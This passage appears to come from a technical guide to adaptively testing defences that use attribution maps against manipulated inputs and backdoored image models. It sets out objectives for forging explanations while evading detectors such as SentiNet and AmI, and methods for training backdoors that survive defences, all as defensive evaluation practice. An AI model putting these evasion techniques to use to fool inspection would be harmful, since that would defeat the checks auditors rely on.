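The obvious strategy fails because its reward for changing the label has no upper limit. The attacker maximises −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If p falls from 0.01 to 0.0000000001, the reward rises by 18.4, even though the label had already changed. The map's error relative to the square starts at only about 0.17, so a perfect square would add less than 17 even if the map had 99 times the label's weight. The search therefore keeps lowering p and does little to improve the map. An attacker can avoid this by aiming for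 a wrong class c and minimising −ln p_c, which can't fall below zero. Raising p_c from 0.9 to 1 gains only 0.11, so the search soon gains more by improving the map.

The number of steps also matters. Hahnemann and colleagues ran the dual attack for 5 to 500 steps. The labels changed early, but the maps needed at least 200 steps to settle near the target. Ordinary adversarial training uses attacks of only 7 steps. A tester who stops when the labels stop changing will find many maps that have not yet settled near the target, and may mistake them for robust ones.

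### Testing against manipulated inputs

These failures suggest a procedure for a defender who expects altered inputs:

1. Specify the whole defence and what the attacker may change, such as 8 brightness levels per pixel or a patch of a certain size. Then stop adjusting the defence.
2. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, say 1 per cent, and set the alarm threshold on clean inputs. Keep that threshold for every attack.
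3. Give the attacker the weights, the explanation method, the detector and all their settings.
4. Optimise the attack through the complete defence, for each of the three goals.
5. Add steps, restarts and other search methods until the results stop improving.

The specification has to include details that reports often omit. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution maps, because every method depends on choices such as the reference value and the way it alters inputs. For a detector, a tester should also record which class the map explains and how many random samples the method uses. Ma and colleagues got different results from AmI on different operating systems and machine-learning frameworks, so the software can matter too.

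Suppose the detector computes a suspicion score s from the map and raises an alarm above the threshold τ. For an explanation-preserving attack, the tester can then minimise

−ln f_c(x′; θ) + λ · max(0, s(x′) − τ)

where f_c is the probability of the wrong class. The second term disappears as soon as the input passes the detector. This is better than asking for a map close to the original, because such a map may still raise an alarm, and a quite different map may not. Tramèr and colleagues recommend objectives of this kind, in which a better value always means a stronger attack.

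Some detectors contain steps with no useful gradient. SentiNet, for example, either includes a pixel in its cut-out region or leaves it out. The tester can keep this hard cut-off when running the detector, but replace it with a gradual one when calculating how to change the image. If the defence uses random numbers, the tester should average this calculation over many random draws. If neither method works, a search that needs only outputs, such as AttaXAI, may still succeed.

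The other two goals need different objectives. A dual attack should aim for a map that fits the false label. A prediction-preserving attack can harm an automatic detector as well as an auditor. An attacker could alter harmless inputs so that they raise alarms until the operator switches the detector off. To test for this, the tester keeps the label unchanged and maximises s.

Testers need to know why an attack failed before they count the failure in the defence's favour. One check is to remove the limit on the perturbation. If every pixel may move by half the brightness range, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey rectangle, and no classifier can label them all correctly. An attack that still fails must be faulty. Tramèr and colleagues found this sign of a faulty attack in the published results of one of the 13 defences.

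The tester should also combine attacks image by image. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another on images 41 to 90. Each succeeds on 50 per cent of the images, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 90 per cent.

### Testing against manipulated parameters

To test a defence against manipulated models, the defender has to build one. The training objective that Noppel and colleagues used for their backdoors is a good starting point. The tester then adds the defence's other steps to the training. If the defence averages maps over noisy copies of the input, the training should include that averaging. If it replaces layers of the network, the tester should train the backdoor to work both before and after the replacement.

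The tester can sometimes train against only some of a defence's components. With SentiNet, for example, the tester can train against the Grad-CAM map alone and run the complete detector afterwards, because a false map is enough to defeat the pasting test, which would be slow to repeat at every training step.

Three controls make the result easier to interpret. First, the defence should catch an ordinary backdoor. If it doesn't, the tester may have installed the defence incorrectly. Second, the hidden backdoor should work when the defence is off. Third, the manipulated model should be accurate enough for a buyer to accept it. If it isn't, the tester has failed to build a usable attack, but someone with more time or better settings might succeed.

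The tester should train one model against the explanation method in use and another against every method the defender might switch to. If the defender picks one of five methods at random, for example, the second model should be trained against all five, because an attacker may guess them all. Computing maps with a method left out of the training then shows how much protection an unexpected method would add.

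A tester who compares models with a clean reference needs several honestly trained models as well as manipulated ones, because the differences among honest models determine the false-positive rate. If none of 20 honest models raises an alarm, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, so an alarm would be a weak basis for accusing a supplier.

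A defender who also faces composite attacks should repeat the input test on a model with an ordinary backdoor.

### What to measure

The most important figure for a detector is the share of attacked inputs that both receive the wrong label and pass the detector. This share can't be calculated from the two separate rates alone. If 60 per cent of attacked inputs receive the wrong label and 60 per cent pass, the attack may succeed on anything from 20 to 60 per cent of them, depending on the overlap. The tester should report this share together with the false-positive rate and the limits placed on the attacker.

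Attribution maps should be evaluated with their own measures. In the next table, θ is the original model, θ* the defended model, x a clean input, x′ an attacked input and r the target map. The names come from Hahnemann and colleagues.

| Measure | What the tester computes | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeability | d(h(x′; θ*), r) | How close the attacker comes to the target map |
| Fooling rate | Share of inputs for which that distance is below a threshold | How often the attacker succeeds |
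| Vulnerability | d(h(x′; θ*), h(x; θ*)) | How far an attack moves the defended model's map |
| Fidelity | d(h(x; θ), h(x; θ*)) | How much the defence changed the maps of clean inputs |
| Deviation | d(h(x; θ), h(x′; θ*)) | How far an attacked map is from the original model's clean map |

The names can be confusing because a low "forgeability" means the attacker can forge the map well, and a low "fidelity" means the defence preserved the clean maps.

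A fooling rate depends on its threshold, and the threshold depends on the target. Hahnemann and colleagues used seven judges to derive thresholds of 0.084 for the square, 0.141 for a map highlighting the right half of the image and 0.132 for the left half. Agreement between the judges, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.73 for the square but only 0.45 for the left half. Distance measures can also rank maps differently. In one of their comparisons, a map with a squared error of 0.03 from the square had a structural similarity of 0.69, while a map with an error of 0.04 had a similarity of 0.81. Reporting the distances as well as the fooling rate lets readers apply a different threshold.

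Earlier studies of adversarial training for attribution maps mostly measured vulnerability, which compares two maps from the same model. The next table shows how this measure can mislead. It compares an undefended network with one trained by X-PGD-AT, the explanation-aware version of a standard method, under an attack designed to make the map show the square while keeping the label unchanged.

| Measure | No defence | X-PGD-AT |
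|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.163 | 0.065 |
| Forgeability | 0.012 | 0.022 |
| Fooling rate | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fidelity | 0 | 0.099 |
| Deviation | 0.163 | 0.146 |

After the training, the attacker still produced the square almost every time, even though the attack's effect, as measured by vulnerability, had fallen by 60 per cent. The training had changed the clean maps considerably and had probably moved them closer to the square, so the attack didn't have to change them as much. Comparing the attacked maps with the original model's clean maps shows almost no improvement.

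The original model is a suitable standard only if it has not been tampered with. If a defender downloads a backdoored model, trains it further and compares its attribution maps with the original's, the comparison measures how well the attacker's maps survived the training. In that case, the defender needs a clean reference model from another source.

### How much weight a map should carry

A defender can also use test results to judge how far a normal-looking map should lower suspicion. Suppose 1 in 100 photographs sent to a face-recognition system is an attack. The table compares AmI's published results with its results under Carlini's attack.

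| | Published results | Carlini's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that pass | 6% | 100% |
| Normal photographs that pass | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Chance that a photograph that passed is an attack | About 1 in 1,500 | About 1 in 90 |

Based on the published figures, passing the detector is strong evidence that a photograph is safe. Against an attacker like Carlini, a pass slightly raises the suspicion that it is unsafe. A defender should therefore calculate how much a pass counts as evidence by testing the detector against the strongest attack the expected attacker could run. If most attacks in that test pass, the defender should not rely on a normal map to clear an input, approve a model or end an investigation.

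An alarm can still be useful, because many attackers won't bother to falsify the attribution map. But it should lead to a closer look rather than an automatic verdict. Even if AmI's published figures hold, only about 1 in 11 of its alarms would be a real attack, because normal photographs are so much more common than attacked ones.

Confidence intervals can help a reader see which parts of a map are unstable. In *Is your explanation stable?*, Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) compute the map for several noisy copies of an input and test whether each feature's median score is above a chosen value. If a pixel's true median is below that value, the probability that 9 out of 10 copies score it above the value is at most about 1 per cent. They report that their method also helps against attacks on the input, including adaptive ones. But the intervals only measure how the map varies under noise, so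 they will be narrow if a manipulated model gives the same false map for every noisy copy, as it can.

The closer look should use evidence that the attacker can't falsify by the same means. A second map from the same model is a poor choice, because one change to the parameters can falsify both. An analyst can run a suspicious Android app on an isolated phone and record what it does. A trigger made of unused web addresses doesn't change which messages the app sends. For an image, the defender can get a label from a separately trained model. For a loan decision, an auditor can compare paired applications.

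If such a check contradicts a normal-looking map, the defender should trust the check, provided it has survived an adaptive test. An attacker who knows about the second image model can try to fool both models with one perturbation, and malware can hide its malicious behaviour when it detects it is running on a test phone. The tester should therefore attack the map and the independent check together, and rely on the combination only as far as the results justify.
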